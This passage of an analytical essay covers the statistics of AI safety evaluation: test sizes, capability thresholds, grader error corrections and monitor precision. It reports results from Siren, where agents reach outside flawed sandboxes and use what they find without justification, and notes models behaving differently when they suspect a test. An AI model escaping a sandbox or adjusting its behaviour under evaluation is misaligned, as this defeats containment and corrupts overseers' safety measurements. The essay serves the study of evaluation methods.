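Two weeks after the release, Anthropic published an account of Siren, a test of this kind. Siren gives a model routine tasks and places something useful just outside a flawed sandbox (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). It has more than 1,700 scenarios, according to Loupia (2026, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*). In a test of that size, rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would mean about 53 and 56 violations. The 95% interval for the difference would run from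 1.0 percentage points in favor of Opus 5.5 to 1.4 in favor of Mythos 5.2, so nobody could tell which model was safer.

Even 1,700 may overstate the evidence. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the scenarios use only 26 flawed sandboxes, and a model that spots the flaw in one may exploit it in many scenarios. But giving both models the same scenarios reduces the number needed, because those on which they behave alike drop out of the comparison. If the models behaved differently on only 2% of scenarios, about 39,000 would be enough instead of 120,000.

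The definition of a violation can matter far more than the sampling error. The Siren researchers distinguish between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. 杨 reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unjustified use was 0.6% to 1.6%. A company with a limit of 5% would reject all of these models under the loosest definition and accept them all under the strictest. Unjustified use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, well below the 39% reported at the release of Mythos 5.2, so the two sets of figures evidently use different definitions or scenarios.

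A close comparison is also sensitive to small biases. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape its behavior in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior.

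As a rough calculation, suppose the same shares held in the sandbox test and neither model ever broke the rules when it suspected a test. The rates in the remaining scenarios would then be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5, reversing their order. That assumption is extreme, but the order would still reverse if awareness cut violations by just over two thirds. Running 120,000 scenarios would not correct for this effect.

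### Measuring ability near a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. How precisely a test measures that ability depends on the number and difficulty of its tasks.

Educational testing has a simple model of this. Put a model's ability a and a task's difficulty b on one scale, so that the chance of success is

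P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The information that a task gives about a model's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model solves the task. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Information is highest, at 0.25, for a task that the model solves half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and to about 0.01 at 99%. A hundred tasks that the model solves half the time therefore give as much information as about 2,500 tasks that it solves 99% of the time, or 1% of the time.

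METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a related curve to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, then fits the model's chance of success against that length. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. When a model's horizon is longer than that, nearly every task is too easy to give much information about where the horizon lies.

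The intervals were already wide before models reached that point. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a threshold had been set anywhere between two and twenty hours, METR could not have confidently said whether the model was above or below it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks and found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.5 spans about a year of progress. To keep the same precision, METR's tasks have to double in length at the same rate, and timing one person on a 27-hour task already takes more than three working days.

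Longer tasks also don't cover everything that matters for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks that call for judgment, on which models are weaker. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A program can check whether code runs, but people have to score work like this, which limits how many such tasks METR can run. The remaining doubt about the models is about how well they do on these tasks.

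METR's assessments before model releases show the effect on actual decisions. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. When a model solves most of the tasks it is given, the results show that it is at least that capable, but not how much more capable it could be. Similarly, a run of tests without a failure sets an upper limit on the failure rate but no useful lower limit.

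By September, METR (2026) was using testing to supplement other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. More benchmarks don't help much if the model does very well on most of them. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

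### How developers decided anyway

A developer can decide from a measurement if its confidence interval lies entirely above or below the threshold, but needs a default if the interval includes the threshold. When the measured value is close to the threshold, the interval almost always includes it, so in practice the developer follows the default.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had not established whether Claude Opus 4 had passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and the less capable Sonnet 4 under Level 2. Under this approach, poor measurement leads to more protection, which gives a developer that wants fewer safeguards a reason to build better tests.

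The rule is hard to follow when the tests stop being informative. According to gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated evaluations, so they no longer helped rule out the autonomy that would require Level 4. Anthropic still released the model under Level 3. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but argued that the decision process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably produce the right decision for the next model.

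The next weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Mythos 5.2, the evidence included a trial in which teams of experts worked with the model. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that the model saved 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, nobody can calculate how close the model is to the threshold or how much testing the decision needs.

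The threshold for AI research does include a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI. This wording was recent, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. Changing a threshold can put a model closer to it or further from it, even if the model stays the same.

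On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a speed-up of about two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. On a ratio scale, two is almost exactly in the middle of that range, so the estimate implies about even odds that the true figure is above the threshold of two.

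More data of the same kind might not have helped. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The estimated speed-up also depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up the research towards the end of that period, as it may have been, the speed-up over a period without AI help would be more than twofold. But Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, and if the average rate in METR's period was slower than that, the relevant speed-up would be smaller.

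People read the same evidence differently. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected when the documentation for Mythos 5.2 did not treat the threshold as met. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Because the policy included the words "or expect", Anthropic could decide without settling whether the current figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

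### Early action and false alarms

Whether to act before the evidence is clear depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. If a false alarm costs F and a missed crossing costs M, acting is better on average whenever the probability of a crossing is above

F / (F + M).

If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 5%, rather than the 50% that would apply if the two mistakes were equally bad. When the odds are even, as with the speed-up at Anthropic, precautions are justified if a missed crossing is worse than a false alarm. To use the formula, though, the developer must estimate the probability by combining the test results with a prior belief.

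Rapid progress strengthens the case for acting early. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by nearly half in the two months a developer spends building harder tasks. The developer may be about to release a new model by the time it has measured the old one precisely.

False alarms also do harm. Claude Fable 5.2 is the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, with stricter filters for requests about cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec reports that in early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally robust. If they are, and if users were asking for similar things, more than half of the earlier blocks gave no extra protection. Checking that claim of equal robustness means comparing two similar levels of protection, and a small loss would take a great many tests to detect.

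For Opus 5.5, Anthropic deliberately accepted some false alarms by choosing a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, while it worked on reducing them. Precautions like this are easier to justify early because the developer can loosen them later. Each false alarm can also do little harm. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user often gets a worse answer rather than none. Delaying a release or abandoning a model over a false alarm does more harm, so the developer should require a higher probability that the danger is real before doing either.

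A developer can also make the system safer, so that its failure rate is further below the limit, instead of measuring the rate more precisely. Halving a failure rate from 0.8 to 0.4 in 10,000 cuts the number of tests needed to show that it is below 1 in 10,000 from 1.4 million to about 131,000. 杨 reports that in Siren, explaining the sandbox and its rules in the system prompt reduced attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. When the researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting holes and checked commands before they ran, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Zero in 1,700 scenarios is still compatible with a rate of about 0.18%, so it is enough to conclude that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

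## Graders that err more often than the model fails

All these calculations assume the failure count is correct. But the count comes from a grader, and when a model rarely fails, even a good grader can make more mistakes than the model does.

### How false flags swamp real failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p. The grader flags a share d of the real failures, which is its detection rate, and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless outputs, which is its false-positive rate. Both kinds of flag go into the result:

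measured rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 outputs, and a grader catches every real failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the grader will flag, on average, one real failure and about ten harmless outputs. The measured failure rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and about ten of every eleven flags are false.

Testing more outputs makes the estimated failure rate more precise but doesn't correct the grader's errors. With 11 flags in 10,000 outputs, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 to 20 per 10,000. With 1,100 flags in a million outputs, it runs from 10.4 to 11.7 per 10,000. Neither interval contains the true rate, but the second looks far more trustworthy because it is narrower.

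| True rate (per 10,000) | Measured rate (per 10,000) | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,008 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 11.0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 99% |

The same grader is adequate for a model that fails a fifth of the time. But at the bottom of the table, a tenfold drop in the model's true failure rate lowers the measured rate by only 8%.

Missed failures lower the measured rate. If the grader misses a tenth of real failures and f is still 1 in 1,000, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader's measured rate is too high when the true rate is below the point where the errors cancel, and too low when it is above. Very rare failures are usually below that point, so their measured rate is usually too high.

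*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an education service that uses 21 automated graders. As the service matured and real failures became rare, a false-positive rate of 1% was enough for false alarms to outnumber real failures and overwhelm the reviewers.

Error rates can be far higher than 1% when the outputs are hard to judge. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, which often produce answers in code or as a story. Its grader missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, partly because its designers preferred false alarms to misses. With those error rates, a system that never gave an unsafe answer would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, and one that gave unsafe answers 10% of the time would have a measured rate of 42.5%. The benchmark's documentation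 warns against reading the absolute rates as precise. The benchmark grades each system relative to a fixed reference system, which reduces the effect of errors common to both.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows d and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (d − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is a standard way of estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language-model graders. In the example above, it gives (11 − 10)/0.999, or about 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate.

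In practice, the tester has to estimate d and f from outputs that people have also labeled. Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows what this does to the corrected rate:

variance = [ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/h + p² d(1 − d)/k ] / (d − f)².

Here m is the measured rate among n outputs, and people have labeled h harmless outputs and k real failures. Running the grader on more outputs shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, the second term, which comes from uncertainty about f, is the main problem.

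Suppose a grader flags ten of 10,000 answers that people have labeled harmless. The exact confidence interval for f, the rate at which the grader flags harmless answers, runs from 4.8 to 18 per 10,000. Subtracting those values from a measured rate of 11 per 10,000 gives a corrected failure rate anywhere from −7 to 6 per 10,000. For rare failures, uncertainty in f gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 3.2 per 10,000, which is 316% of a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and 3,160% of a true rate of 1 in 100,000. For a model that fails a fifth of the time, the standard error is about 2.5 per 10,000, or 0.13% of the true rate.

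With the correction, estimating a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% would take ten million labeled harmless answers. People grading the model's outputs directly, without error, would need to read one million. The ratio is f/p, the rate at which the grader wrongly flags harmless outputs divided by the model's failure rate, so the correction takes more human work than it saves when f is larger than p. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the correction beats human grading, and for rare failures it is roughly that f must be smaller than p. The correction helps most when about half of the answers fail. None of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough to beat human grading on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

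*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pass-or-fail decisions. A true rate is below a limit L exactly when the expected measured rate is below f + (d − f) × L. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the grader in the example, the new limit is 11 in 10,000, while a model that never failed would score 10. The method then lowers the new limit to allow for uncertainty about f and d. With 10,000 labeled harmless answers, it drops to about 5.8 in 10,000, so the method would normally reject a model that never fails. The method works for limits like the 25% that Feng and colleagues use as an illustration. Even there, they found a large gap in performance between the practical methods and a version of their test that was given the grader's exact error rates.

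A grader's false-positive rate drops out of the difference between two models' scores only if it is the same for both models, and it may not be. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one grader had a d − f of 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with human labels from only one of them, a comparison in the more difficult subject favored the wrong model with high confidence.

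When failures are rare, a much smaller difference in the grader's error rates can mislead. If two models both fail once in 10,000 times, and the grader wrongly flags 10 in 10,000 harmless answers from one and 15 from the other, the second model looks 45% worse (16 flags against 11). The grader could flag the second model more often just because that model discusses the danger at greater length before it declines.

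### Having people check the grader's work

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, corrects for the grader's errors without separate estimates of d and f. The tester runs the grader on all the outputs and has people label a random sample of them. The estimate is the grader's overall failure rate plus the average of the human label minus the grader's label in the sample. If the grader's rate is 11 in 10,000, and people find 10 fewer failures per 10,000 than the grader does in the sample, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The method is unbiased however bad the grader is, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random.

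Testers may add known failures to a random sample because it contains few rare ones. Lee and colleagues show that this biases the method, because the difference between human and automated labels in the sample no longer matches the difference in the full set. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid after this change if the grader's error rates stay the same.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid the noise from false flags either, since they still make up most of the difference between the grader's labels and the human labels. A refinement called PPI++ weights the grader's results to minimize the variance. For a grader with many more false flags than correct ones, the best weight is close to zero, and the method becomes little more than human grading of the sample.

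Two-stage checking makes better use of people's time. They read every output that the grader flagged and a random sample of the rest, and the estimate is

p = m × (share of flagged outputs that are failures) + (1 − m) × (share of unflagged outputs that are failures).

Suppose the grader has processed a million outputs with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. It catches 90% of failures, f is 1 in 1,000, and people have time to read 10,000 outputs.

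| What people read | Method | Standard error (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random outputs | Human labels alone | 1.0 |
| 10,000 random outputs | Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.5 |
| 10,000 random outputs | Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 |
| 10,000 random outputs | PPI++ with the best weight | 0.96 |
| All 1,090 flagged outputs and 8,910 others | Two-stage checking | 0.35 |

Two-stage checking does best because false flags no longer affect the estimate once reviewers have read them. More than nine tenths of the remaining variance comes from the failures the grader missed. There are ten of these among almost 999,000 unflagged outputs, and a sample of 8,910 has only about a 9% chance of including any. Reviewers therefore usually find 90 failures among the flagged outputs and none in the unflagged sample, which gives an estimated rate of 0.9 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the rate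 of missed failures could still be as high as 3.4 in 10,000, almost four times that estimate. If the sample does include one missed failure, it counts as 112 failures, and the estimate rises from 0.9 to 2.0 in 10,000.

Reading enough unflagged outputs to learn how many failures the grader misses takes nearly as much work as grading without a machine. To show that misses add less than a tenth to the rate found, people would have to read about 330,000 unflagged outputs without finding a failure. Lowering the grader's cut-off takes less work, and is sensible when people will remove the extra false flags anyway. If a lower cut-off produced 5,000 flags and caught 99% of failures, the standard error would fall by half, to about 0.17, but the tester would still need evidence that the grader catches 99%.

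Testing the grader on known failures can provide that evidence. If it catches all 300 out of 300, its detection rate for failures of that kind is probably at least 99%. MagicSchool keeps a pool of severe failures for this purpose. Severe failures are also likely to be the easiest to recognize, so a good result is only weak evidence that the grader catches subtle ones. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm in ways that a grader does not detect, and no collection of known failures would include those.

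Some apparent false flags are real failures. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested graders on answers that were supposed to follow a set of source passages. The researchers tried to induce one particular false claim, and they counted a flag as false if the answer avoided that claim. When people reviewed 25 of these flags, 22 pointed to a different factual error, two came from mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear. Because the graders were asked to find any error and the labels recorded only one, a correction based on those labels would have subtracted real errors from the result.

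### When "at least one harmful output" is believable

Repeated sampling gives a grader many chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 10,000 harmless answers. If a model answered each of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests 10,000 times and every answer was harmless, this grader would still flag at least one answer for about 198 of the requests.

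Their results suggest that the false-positive rate was lower than that. Only 17.9% of requests drew a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B. If the grader was equally likely to err on every request, its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers was at most about one in 51,000. At that rate, at least 68% of requests would still have drawn a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 74.0% reported, but Phi-4's 27.1% could fall to 11%. The grader's error rate may well have differed between models and between requests, though. The grader was a small model, fine-tuned from Gemma-2B, and it has more text to misread when a model writes more before refusing.

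The best check is for people to read the flagged answers. One confirmed harmful answer per request is enough, so about 880 confirmed answers would support the figures for all five models. Relying on the grader's false-positive rate is much harder, because the rate has to be below one in 195,000 for false flags to affect no more than 5% of requests. Showing that takes about 585,000 harmless answers without a single false flag.

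The readers should see flagged and unflagged answers mixed together, without the grader's scores, so that the flags don't influence them. A study should also report how many answers the grader flagged for each request. If the false-flag rate f is 1 in 10,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of five or more false flags on one request is only 0.4%. But five nearly identical answers may all contain the same phrase that misleads the grader, so someone still has to read them.

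According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that a model can produce it by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the same procedure would yield a false finding. In Kaur's example, one unchecked flag among 10,000 answers has an ε of 63%, so it multiplies the odds by at most 1.6. If a reader then checks the flags and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, ε falls to about 1% and the factor rises to about 100.

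### Borderline outputs

Some outputs don't have a clear right label. One answer described making a fake passport as illegal, then gave general steps "for educational purposes". Angell and colleagues' grader scored it at 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the answer is a failure, depending on how useful the steps are.

Suppose that 10,000 outputs contain one that is clearly harmful and five that are borderline. A lenient grader counts 1 harmful output and a strict one counts 6. If the model instead produced 2,000 clearly harmful outputs, the same five borderline cases would change the count from 2,000 to 2,005. The statistical corrections can't show whether 1 or 6 is right, because they treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or resolve disagreements by a fixed procedure.

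The cut-off for a grader's score therefore helps define what the test measures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) define a rare failure as an output whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Changing the threshold changes the probability they estimate, although their method can reuse the same samples. Kaur notes that a stricter grader can make a category of harm common enough to measure with a feasible number of tests. But the measured rate then covers mostly borderline outputs. To estimate how often severe ones occur, the developer also needs to know what share of the flagged outputs are severe.

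Written rules make the definition more stable. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, counts a short answer as a successful jailbreak if the question needed only a short answer. It also reports its grader's error rates for each model and subject area, with confidence intervals, at a cut-off of 0.5. For rare failures, reporting the failure rate at several cut-offs would also help. If the rate rises from 1 to 6 in 10,000 between two reasonable cut-offs, that range matters more than the confidence interval around either number.

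### OpenAI's estimates for rare conversations

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% is 250,000. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

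OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would give a rate of 0.01% even if no user showed any signs of psychosis or mania.

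These percentages describe what users write, so measuring the rate of bad replies also requires judging how ChatGPT answered. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real traffic. A constant number of false flags would make such an improvement look smaller than it is. For example, if 5 false flags were added to each count, a real drop from 10 bad replies to 2 would appear as a drop from 15 to 7, or 53% instead of 80%. The improvement could also look larger than it is, because OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, and the model may have learned to satisfy the guidelines more than to help users.

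Outside judgment offers some protection against that. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a larger reduction, but the results aren't directly comparable because the clinicians reviewed deliberately difficult conversations and used a different baseline model. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI expects to keep refining its definitions and tools, and says later measurements may not be comparable with these.

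### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

A bad grader is one of many flaws that can make a very low estimate meaningless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a general argument about such estimates. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives that probability only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The overall probability is

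P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Similarly, when a model rarely fails, false flags can outnumber real failures even if the grader rarely errs.

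One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often scientific work is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a statistical model, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

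Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk of a collision turning the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in 10¹² per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed matters as much as the probability of a flaw.

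Later writers sometimes leave out that second probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider had a one in 10 to one in 100 chance of being wrong, and says that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. In *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, Sandberg writes that an argument for zero risk establishes only about a 99% chance of zero risk. Both statements are about how much an argument can rule out, and neither means that the risk of disaster is 1%.

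Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good estimate of how likely a collider disaster is if the argument fails. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, David Thorstad (2025) objects to giving implausible claims about the far future a substantial probability without evidence, since most of the strong claims one could invent deserve an extremely low probability. On this view, the second term might be negligible. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default.

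Another objection is that people can overcorrect. *Advancing Certainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that its readers are too afraid of overconfidence, and uses the collider as an example. Ord and colleagues accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, because otherwise nobody could run a lottery, but lottery odds follow from a simple mechanism that people can inspect. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, sides with Ord and colleagues, and distinguishes the confidence a model gives from the lower confidence a person should have after allowing for flaws in the model.

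Ord and colleagues also raise and answer several objections to their argument. An error could mean that the true risk is lower than estimated rather than higher, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The argument doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Even if there is a 90% chance that the argument itself is wrong, a report's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

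Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully with probability 5 in 10¹². Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the grader misses a whole type of harmful answer and that, if it does, Phi-4 gives such answers once in 100,000 times. This possibility alone adds one in 100 million to the expected failure rate, which is 2,000 times the original estimate. The estimate can still be useful for ranking requests by risk, but it is not good evidence that the true rate is close to 5 in 10¹².

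Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why black holes would be harmless, each of which would still apply if the previous one failed. Additional arguments help only to the extent that their flaws are independent. Checking a failure rate with a second sampling method is therefore not enough if both methods use the same grader, because the grader's mistakes will affect both results.

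## Monitors that look for rare cases in deployment

A tester who knows how often a grader wrongly flags harmless outputs can correct the measured failure rate. But someone running a monitor has to decide about each conversation separately. If about 1,000 of 1,009 alarms are false, they still need to find out which nine are real.

Like a grader, a monitor has a detection rate and a false-positive rate. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and its alarm level is the share of all cases that it flags. Most monitors score each case, and the operator sets the alarm level by choosing the score that triggers an alarm. When real cases are much rarer than false alarms, the alarm level nearly equals the false-positive rate.

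### Precision when real cases are rare

Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is a serious attempt at misuse. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. A million conversations then contain ten real cases, and the monitor flags nine of them along with about 1,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is 9/1,009, or 0.9%. For a base rate p (the share of cases that are real), a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f,

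precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Catching all ten real cases would raise the precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate f must fall to about p × d, which is 0.9 in 100,000 here.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do. Several detectors whose published results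 he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his example.

The result also depends on whether a case is a single message or a whole conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of harmless 20-message conversations. A false-positive rate per message therefore can't be combined directly with a base rate per conversation.

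### Measuring a monitor at a strict alarm level

A useful monitor for rare cases needs a very low false-positive rate, which is as hard to measure as an equally low failure rate. If the true false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, a test with 300,000 harmless cases produces about 30 false alarms, which gives an exact 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.4 per 10,000. At the same rate, a test with 5,000 harmless cases has a 61% chance of producing no false alarms.

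*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of about that size. Classifiers that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. If the classifiers only ever added refusals, the exact interval runs from 0.23% to 0.59%. The sample was large enough to measure that rate but would have been far too small to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

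In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version in a shadow deployment for a month, scoring live queries without acting on the scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. A month of traffic is enough to measure the flag rate very precisely, but that rate alone doesn't show how many flags were correct. If 1 in 100,000 queries were real misuse, at most 2% of the flags could have been correct.

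The same threshold can also produce different alarm rates on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. A test can miss this kind of change if its harmless cases are too uniform. In an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, a US defense research agency, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but false-positive rates did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic.

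The detection rate is hard to measure for a different reason, the shortage of real cases. If a monitor catches nine of ten known cases, the exact interval for its detection rate runs from 55% to almost 100%. Narrowing that to about five percentage points either way takes roughly 140 known cases. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, people would have to read about 14 million randomly chosen conversations to find that many. Developers may instead collect cases that an earlier version of the monitor flagged, but this makes the detection rate look too high, because the cases that version missed are left out of the test.

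Another option is to write artificial cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes text. They trained probes to recognize spam using one to ten real examples and more written by another model. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the style of the generated text. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other.

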